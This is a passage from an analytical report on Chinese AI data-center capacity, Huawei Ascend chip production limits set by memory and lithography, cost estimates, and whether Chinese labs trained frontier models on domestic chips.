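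For Horinger, the ratio of computing to power is more reliable than the total. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the campus from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e and from 184 to 170 megawatts, according to its *AI data centers updates*, but the ratio fell by less than 2%. If the cooling estimate is too high, the power and chip estimates are both too high, and the error largely cancels in the ratio. The ratio's accuracy depends on whether Epoch AI has the right chip and the right power per chip.

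The same calculation can be made for newer chips using a building under construction at Horinger. It can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 with Ascend 950DTs. Assuming the district's 76% occupancy, Epoch AI projects that about 76,000 chips would add 135 megawatts and 37,000 H100e, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt would supply about 560,000 chips, equivalent to only about 270,000 H100e.

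The newer 950 does so much worse than the 910C partly because its processor dies (pieces of silicon) are smaller. They measure about 400 square millimeters each, while the two in the 910C measure about 665. Much of the silicon for the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, but Huawei has to rely far more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the 950. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature production line, so Huawei probably chose smaller ones to get more working chips. It also gave up some of the remaining area to circuits that make the chip easier to program.

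The other reason is the scoring. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format used for most frontier training, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed and scores it at 0.76. For 8-bit floating-point work, though, the 910C still runs at its 16-bit speed of about 0.75 petaflops, while the H100 reaches nearly 2. Using those speeds would lower the 910C's score to about 0.38 and Horinger's ratio to around 240,000 H100e per gigawatt, a little below the 950DT's. The newer 950DT is thus slightly better per watt for 8-bit training but probably worse for 16-bit work, because a chip's speed usually halves when the numbers double in length.

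### The same gigawatt in the United States

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has nearly a gigawatt of Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists it at 1,112,000 H100e on 946 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In June, Epoch AI projected that the Abilene site would reach about 1 million H100e by November. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* covers an older data center near Colossus 2 that has a mixture of Nvidia chips.

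| Site | Chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190,000 |
| Horinger, planned building | Ascend 950DT | 135 | 37,000 | 270,000 |
| Horinger, operating | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476,000 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | about 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
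| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing as Horinger, but much of that gap comes from its larger size. Per megawatt, it has about 2.5 times as much as Horinger today and over four times as much as the planned 950DT building. A gigawatt of 910Cs therefore provides as much computing as about 400 megawatts of Blackwells, and a gigawatt of 950DTs as much as about 230. The difference may soon grow, since Nvidia claims that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt.

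Huawei's chips compare better on memory speed. At 2.5 H100e per chip, Colossus 2 has roughly 470,000 Blackwells per gigawatt, and each reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second. A gigawatt of Huawei equipment would have 560,000 950DTs, each reading at 4 terabytes a second. The Huawei site would therefore have about 60% of Colossus 2's memory speed per gigawatt, but only 23% of its H100e. A lab that mainly runs finished models for customers would lose less by using Huawei chips than one that mainly trains new models. A site with 950PRs would not have this advantage, because their memory is less than half as fast.

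A full gigawatt of Chinese chips would still be a major data center. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site was about 300,000 H100e in June 2025 and 470,000 that December. A Z.ai site full of Huawei chips in July 2026 would have had 270,000 to 476,000 H100e, putting it seven months to a little over a year behind the record. The delay is fairly short, but the record has been doubling about every seven months.

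### If the gigawatt or the chips are different

These figures assume that Z.ai has a gigawatt of IT power, but the reported gigawatt may be the grid connection. Epoch AI assumes that a site's total peak power is 1.2 times its IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times at others. At the higher ratio, a gigawatt from the grid leaves 714 megawatts of IT power. Racks may also be partly empty, as at Horinger.

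| Assumption | H100e with Ascend 910C | H100e with Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt of IT power, full | 476,000 | 270,000 |
| 1 gigawatt from the grid, full | 340,000 | 190,000 |
| 1 gigawatt from the grid, 76% full | 260,000 | 150,000 |

The supplier is also unknown, and other Chinese chips may be much weaker. The chips at China Unicom's site in Xining average only about 0.16 petaflops each. If that rating is for 16-bit numbers, each chip is equivalent to about 0.16 H100e, roughly a fifth of a 910C. Such chips probably use less power, so a gigawatt site could hold more of them, but how much of the difference that would make up can't be estimated without their power figures.

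None of the totals allows for time lost to breakdowns or immature software, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further below their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

### What 100,000 chips would use

In August Z.ai reported using more than 100,000 domestic chips for inference. 100,000 chips would draw about 180 megawatts at 1.8 kilowatts each, or 150 megawatts at the 910C's 1.5 kilowatts. If the chips are Huawei's, the lower number may be closer, because Z.ai is more likely to have had 910Cs or 950PRs in August than 950DTs, which were due to enter mass production only in the second half of 2026.

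Even if all 100,000 chips were at the new site, they would use only 15 to 18% of a gigawatt of IT power, or 20 to 25% if the gigawatt includes cooling. Their computing power would equal 50,000 to 76,000 H100e, at most about as much as Horinger. The largest AI data center in the world had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024.

DeepSeek's plans have a similar gap between power and chips. It plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These would draw about 290 megawatts, less than a third of its planned gigawatt. The final number of chips could be much higher, but Chinese labs may be securing power and buildings well before they can get the chips to fill them.

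A full Z.ai site would also stand out among Chinese data centers, with three to six times as much computing as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data center hubs and examined several of the largest sites in depth. In November, almost four months after Bloomberg's report, they judged that only two of these were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, the data center company VNET's site in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. They could have missed the Z.ai site, since Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing. But the enormous amount of cooling equipment needed for a full gigawatt of chips is hard to hide from a satellite.

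### What would it cost to fill?

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far. The estimate uses the same rate Epoch AI applies to every data center, about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so it isn't separate evidence about Chinese prices. The rate includes $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for construction, land and utilities. Epoch AI uses a single rate because the cost of AI chips per watt has changed little over time, but it acknowledges that real costs vary a great deal.

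Chinese prices suggest a lower total. ChinaTalk estimates that constructing a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, so a one-gigawatt building in China would cost about $6 billion. It also estimates that a CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million. Filling the building with 910Cs would take about 1,700 of these systems, which would cost nearly $14 billion and bring the total to around $20 billion. With 950DTs at 250,000 yuan each, the chips alone would cost about $21 billion and the whole site at least $27 billion.

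Z.ai has raised roughly $4.6 billion on the stock market, which is 12% of Epoch AI's figure and 23% of the lowest Chinese estimate. That is less than the price ChinaTalk gives for an empty gigawatt building. Z.ai also had private investors before it went public and may have borrowed, but such a large shortfall strengthens the case that another company owns most of the site.

The sums involved make it likely that the site is mostly empty, though Z.ai's finances alone don't show this, because a richer owner could have paid for the chips as well as the building. Building and filling the site by July would have cost around $20 billion even at the lowest estimate. That is about what Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and for the first time on record all three spent more cash than they brought in. A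 landlord could have put up the building for less than a third of the $20 billion and left the chips for later.

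## Can China make enough chips to fill such a site?

Chips are scarce, so money alone would not have filled the Z.ai site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and a full gigawatt would take roughly 40% of them. Huawei can't make more mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. SMIC could probably make processors for several million chips a year.

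### The processor

An Ascend begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a processor die. The export controls keep Huawei from ordering its dies from TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, which has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC's older machines can't print the finest lines in one pass, so it prints them in several. Each extra pass takes time, adds expense, and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before 2030.

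The controls leave SMIC with usable machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), reports that in September 2025 the Dutch company ASML could still sell China its NXT:1980 scanner, which is good enough for 7-nanometer-class chips. Chinese companies also stocked up on Japanese and Dutch equipment whenever those countries took months to match a new American rule.

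SMIC's larger problem is yield, the share of dies that work, which falls steeply as dies get larger. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimeter phone processor would yield only 12% on an 800-square-millimeter die. The same arithmetic gives about 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies and 35% for the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones, so it would produce around 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. Each chip uses two dies, so a wafer would make about seven 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. The 950s would provide more than twice as many H100e, although each 950 is weaker than a 910C. The 70% is an assumption and SMIC's real yields may differ, but the calculation shows why Huawei accepted a new chip that is slower than the old one.

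Until recently Huawei had a source of dies besides SMIC. It obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of the controls, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by about the middle of 2026.

They also argued that SMIC could take over. They estimated its capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. At 50 good dies per wafer, all the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's 2026 capacity. At a third of that yield, the chips would still need less than a fifth of that capacity.

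But SMIC's 7-nanometer-class line was running at more than 93% of capacity in July, Tom's Hardware reported, so Huawei can get more Ascend dies only if SMIC expands or makes fewer other chips. Phone processors are the obvious ones to cut. Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still order theirs from TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's lines for AI chips. Huawei is also building its own factories.

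### The memory

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to stack eight or more thin memory dies and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. The dies can crack or warp, and a single bad connection can ruin a stack. The three companies that dominate the market, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are not allowed to sell separate stacks to China. China's leading memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is still learning to make HBM.

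In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that about 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-layer HBM3 are usable and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, which together give an overall yield of about 25%. They expect lower yields for taller stacks and for HBM3E, the next generation.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry. Ordinary memory has been extremely profitable during the worldwide shortage, and a wafer used for it yields more than three times as many bits as one used for HBM. By the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Its stock market listing prospectus does not mention HBM, though Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to shift more capacity to it.

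Huawei has therefore relied on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, before the US rule took effect at the end of 2024. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei designed the 910C, its main product of 2025, but depended on foreign factories for the chip's most important parts. A teardown found dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

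The shortage also explains why Huawei split the 950 into two versions. At the start of 2026 CXMT could not make enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it made plenty of LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. Huawei apparently put something close to LPDDR into the 950PR, which processes prompts, a task that depends less on memory speed, and saved HBM for the 950DT. Huawei calls the memory in both versions its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI notes that a purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The timing also fits, since the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter, while Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth.

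### Packaging

In the last step, a packaging company mounts the dies and the HBM stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these packages work. A failure at this stage can waste good memory and processors, and the risk grows as Huawei puts more silicon into each chip.

Still, the controls probably limit packaging less than any other step. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for decades, often for foreign customers, and much of the equipment for joining dies is outside the controls. Packaging could become a tighter limit later, because Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations of chips. SMIC's processes will improve only slightly, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package.

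### How many Ascends in 2026?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025. For 2026 it adds up the chips that each source of memory can support.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million would support 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled HBM in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000, for a total of 430,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026.

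CXMT and a smaller Chinese manufacturer, XMC, could supply HBM for about 240,000 950DTs, and smuggling could supply HBM for another 80,000. Huawei's reported target for the 950PR is 750,000 chips.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
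| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 862,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what it expects from Nvidia. The table's total is slightly lower because it uses rounded scores for each chip.

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, but the numbers that add up to it are less certain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls its estimate highly speculative. The number of 950DTs also depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Both are reasonable for a company that is just starting up production,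 but a somewhat faster start would raise the number considerably.

### What would one gigawatt take?

Each 910C uses about 1.5 kilowatts and each 950 about 1.8, including their share of the servers and network. At those rates, Huawei's entire 2026 output could use about 2.6 gigawatts, and filling a 1-gigawatt site would take 39% of the chips. This assumes that the 950PR draws as much power as the 950DT. It probably draws somewhat less, in which case the site would need more chips.

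| If the site used only | Chips needed | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output of that chip | Share of Huawei's 2026 output in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 660,000 | 153% | 58% |
| 950DT | 560,000 | 175% | 32% |
| 950PR | 560,000 | 75% | 32% |

Huawei will not make enough 910Cs or 950DTs in 2026 to fill a 1-gigawatt site with either chip alone. It could make enough 950PRs, but these are the least suitable of the three for generating answers.

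The July date makes a full site even less plausible. If Huawei made 910Cs and 950PRs at a steady rate, it produced about 590,000 in the first half of 2026, which would use almost exactly a gigawatt. Z.ai would have needed to get all of them and have them installed within three weeks. Even if chips made in 2025 are counted, a full site would have taken nearly half of Huawei's output over the 18 months, and some of that output went to Huawei's own data centers and to much richer customers such as ByteDance.

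If the gigawatt is the capacity of the grid connection and the racks are 76% full, the site would need 21% of Huawei's 2026 output instead of 39%. A favored customer could get that many chips over a year or so, though it is still a lot for one lab. The 100,000 domestic chips that Z.ai reported in August are far easier to explain, because even if they were all Ascends, they would be about 7% of what Huawei made in the 18 months to June.

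Other labs want the same chips. DeepSeek reportedly wants 160,000 950DTs, mainly for inference according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, although DeepSeek can spread its purchases over a longer period.

### Could other Chinese companies supply the rest?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output, measured in computing power. If so, Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and other Chinese chipmakers will together add about 220,000 H100e in 2026. If their chips matched the 950DT's computing power per watt, they would fill only about 0.8 gigawatts. Less efficient chips could fill the full gigawatt, but with less total computing power.

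Some of these companies are growing quickly. Reuters reported in September, citing one source, that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, had doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by handing over chips it had set aside for itself. Huawei is ByteDance's largest domestic supplier, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate China's AI servers. There are no comparably specific volumes for Cambricon, Hygon or T-Head, so the 20% for all of Huawei's rivals is a rough figure.

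Z.ai could plausibly combine several brands of chips, and its purchase of XCore Sigma would help. But designers other than Huawei can't do much to relieve a national shortage, because they also need HBM. Epoch AI expects them to take a growing part of CXMT's supply, reducing Huawei's share from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

Rising prices suggest that buyers are competing hard for the available chips. Reuters reported that the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September, and that of a 910C board from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Sellers normally have to discount older chips as new ones approach. Reuters' sources attributed the increases to the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market for several times the price elsewhere.

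### Forecasts to 2030

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will need a new source of memory for 430,000 chips a year to keep its output from falling. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from about 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. From this, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equivalent to just under 1 million H100s in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, compared with about 120,000 in 2026. At the 950DT's computing power per watt, those chips would fill three or four one-gigawatt sites, or fewer if later chips are more efficient.

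This forecast leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but that could change if HBM stays scarce. The forecast also leaves out smuggling. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied. Huawei's output would reach about 11 million H100e, but the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

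Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030, based on favorable assumptions. It assumes that China will process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in a year, and a 1-gigawatt site would need only a small share of them. But 2 million wafers is well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and the calculation relies on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei has not announced.

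CXMT might also move faster than these forecasts assume. According to Wang and colleagues, its total capacity should reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so HBM will still use less than a tenth of it. If Beijing insisted, CXMT could convert more lines, although it would need more equipment. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of storage chips, plans to devote half of a new plant to the type of memory die used in HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. One of its suppliers thought YMTC would eventually make good HBM. *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) reported that experts disagreed over whether CXMT's soaring share price reflected a lasting change or a temporary memory shortage.

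### Have the forecasts been too low?

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis now both put 2025 output at about that number.

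The same thing seems to be happening in 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. McGuire's middle forecast was 1 million chips, and Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would fall short of that without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is well above all three.

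Most of the surprise comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed chips with slower memory as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale inference, but Huawei found a part of inference where they are useful. The forecasts were therefore less accurate about the number of chips than about computing power. McGuire's million chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, would equal about 630,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate of computing power is 40% higher.

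The evidence since September 2026 is mixed and does not show another jump in supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. Nvidia's sales there had collapsed, so Xu's claim may well be true but is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei can make.

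By the end of August, CXMT was producing small quantities of HBM3E, which T-Head and Cambricon were testing with their processors, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*, which relays a report by The Information. In late October, two people familiar with the matter said that CXMT would start regular production even though as little as 20% of its chips were usable (Reuters, *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that about 70% of SK Hynix's chips are usable and that CXMT planned to start within two months.

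However, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, because 240,000 950DTs with four stacks each would need almost a million working stacks from CXMT and XMC. Either Huawei will make fewer 950DTs in 2026 than Epoch AI expects, or more of their memory is foreign. In the second case, Huawei's output would not fall, but it would be more vulnerable to better enforcement of export controls.

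### Which control limits output most?

The thresholds on finished chips don't directly affect how many Ascends Huawei can make. If anything, they increase demand for Ascends by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China.

That leaves the controls on memory and equipment, and in 2026 memory is the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, but more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for every processor die that China could produce. Chinese officials' requests in trade talks also suggest that memory is the tighter limit. In 2025, they asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

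The equipment controls will probably matter more toward 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese suppliers to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about 3 times to 9 times, partly because SMIC can't make denser processors without better lithography machines. Equipment also affects the memory shortage. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's decision to start production at low yields to the shortage and to restrictions on importing critical tools.

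The memory rule would have limited Huawei sooner if it had taken effect immediately. BIS gave companies about a month to comply, and in that time Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China. Based on Epoch AI's figure for packaging yield, those stacks were enough for about 700,000 910Cs, slightly more than a 1-gigawatt site would hold.

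## Can Chinese chips train a leading model?

Chinese chips have probably trained at least one very large model from scratch, the food delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Z.ai's technical report doesn't support the many articles that say the company trained its leading GLM models entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence is much stronger for inference, which both Z.ai and DeepSeek now run on Chinese chips on a large scale.

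### Why training is harder

For inference, an operator can run many separate copies of a model, each on its own small group of chips. If one group fails, the others keep serving users.

Thousands of chips work together to train one model. Developers divide the model and the training data among them, and each chip calculates how its share of the parameters should change. The chips must combine their results before any can begin the next step, so they all wait for the slowest. If one chip breaks, the whole run usually stops, and developers restart it from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint.

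Training on a large cluster is interrupted often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 technical report on Llama 3. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would stop about once an hour. Meta still kept its cluster productive more than 90% of the time because it could find faults and restart quickly. A lab with less mature hardware and software may not be able to do that.

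### Utilization

Even when nothing breaks, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Engineers measure this loss with model FLOPs utilization, or simply utilization, which is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into the model's own calculations. It affects training time as follows:

Training time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilization × productive share of time)

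Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ calculations and a lab has 50,000 chips rated at 0.4 petaflops each, about the 16-bit speed of one of the two dies in an Ascend 910C. At full speed they would finish in just under six days. In practice the same chips might take two weeks or almost three months:

| Utilization | Productive share of time | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 15 days |
| 30% | 60% | 32 days |
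| 12% | 60% | 80 days |

Two teams training models on Ascends reported raising utilization from below 20% to at least 30%. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave an existing DeepSeek model further training on Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system. Utilization started at 11.67%, and communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. The team raised utilization to 34.22% by dividing the work differently and rewriting slow pieces of code. When Huawei trained the model described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), it reached 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9% on about 4,000.

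These percentages are respectable even by Nvidia's standards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for another model trained on Nvidia B300s in steady running, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. But the percentages don't account for how fast each chip is. At 21%, a B300 does about 0.47 petaflops of useful 16-bit work, while a 910C at 34% does only about 0.26.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates a much larger gap. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 (the B300 as sold in 72-chip racks) does eight to ten times as much useful training work as a 910C or 950DT, but only about three to five times as much inference. The training estimate is plausible for a lab that trains well with 8-bit numbers and loses little time to failures. The Beam figures suggest that some Nvidia users fall far short of that.

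### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek provided the first public test of Huawei's Ascend chips at a leading lab. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascends after Chinese authorities encouraged it to use them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software.

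Yet Huawei had reported only three months earlier training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model of nearly a trillion parameters, on the same line of chips, with results comparable to R1's. Huawei's team had an advantage because it used a simulator to find a model design that would run well on Ascends, while DeepSeek had developed its methods on Nvidia hardware and would have had to adapt them.

### Did Z.ai train GLM-5 on Ascends?

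GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, needs far fewer calculations than using every parameter would. Z.ai trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens. By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

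Intelligibberish's *GLM-5* (2026), a post on a small website, states that Z.ai trained the model on 100,000 Ascend 910Bs with Huawei's MindSpore software. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), makes no such claim. Its section on Chinese chips is about running the finished model, which the team adapted to seven brands of Chinese chips and compressed to fit on a single Ascend server. According to Reuters, Z.ai said when it released the model that it had used Chinese chips for inference. If Z.ai had also trained a leading model without Nvidia chips, it would have had every reason to announce it.

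Z.ai probably used Nvidia chips for at least part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. During this stage, the team tried an operation written in Nvidia's CUDA and found that it destabilized training. The team also generated the model's answers with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910B and 910C don't support in hardware. The sections on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, don't identify the hardware, so Z.ai may have used some Ascends for that stage.

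The claim that GLM-5 was trained on Ascend chips with MindSpore may have started with a different model. In January 2026 Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, a much smaller model that generates pictures, that way. Someone could easily have attributed the same setup to GLM-5 a month later.

News reports made the same claim about GLM-5.2 in June. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* describes the model as "purportedly trained entirely on Huawei Ascend chips", while Digital Today's *Z.ai unveils GLM-5.2 trained with only Huawei chips without Nvidia* states the claim without qualification in its headline. GMT8 Press's summary of the release mentions eight Chinese chip brands, but only for inference. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, which draws on Z.ai's official documents, likewise lists Ascends among the hardware for serving the model.

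GLM-5.2 would be strong evidence if the claim were true. It ranked first among open models and third among all models on a widely used index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, although it scored half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of very long coding tasks. But the same article describes GLM-5.2 as built on GLM-5 and lists its training methods as undisclosed, so the doubts about GLM-5 also apply to GLM-5.2. These doubts also weaken the case that Huawei supplied the new data center, because Tom's Hardware inferred this from the reported training on Ascends.

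### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Cunningham points out that neither Huawei nor Reuters specified which stage of training. This matters because pre-training is the most demanding stage.

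DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), mentions Huawei's Ascend chips when describing a method for overlapping communication with computation. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, reported speedups for inference, and published the CUDA version. This shows that DeepSeek has done serious work on Ascends, but not that it pre-trained V4 on them.

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. That many Ascend 910Cs could have pre-trained V4-Pro in about seven and a half weeks, assuming 30% utilization and 60% productive time. But Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, and that its Ascends could handle inference and much of post-training, the later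 stages that refine a pre-trained model.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan made a far more explicit claim on 30 June 2026, writing in the model card for *LongCat-2.0* that it trained and deployed the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large linked systems of specialized AI chips. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 48 billion per token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan reports that it never had to roll the training back to an earlier state.

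The card doesn't name the chips or give their number. The figure of 50,000 Chinese-made chips comes from Meituan's announcement, reported in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Cunningham rules out the Ascend 910C because it has 128 gigabytes of memory, while Meituan described its accelerators as having less than an Nvidia H800, which has 80. He suggests the chips were older 910Bs.

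But a 910C has two dies with 64 gigabytes each, and Huawei's software treats each die as a separate device. Outside observers inferred that Meituan used 910Cs partly from the 64 gigabytes per die, according to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. The 910C is also more likely because Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines, and a CloudMatrix 384 has 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. If Meituan counted dies, its 50,000 accelerators were about 25,000 chips.

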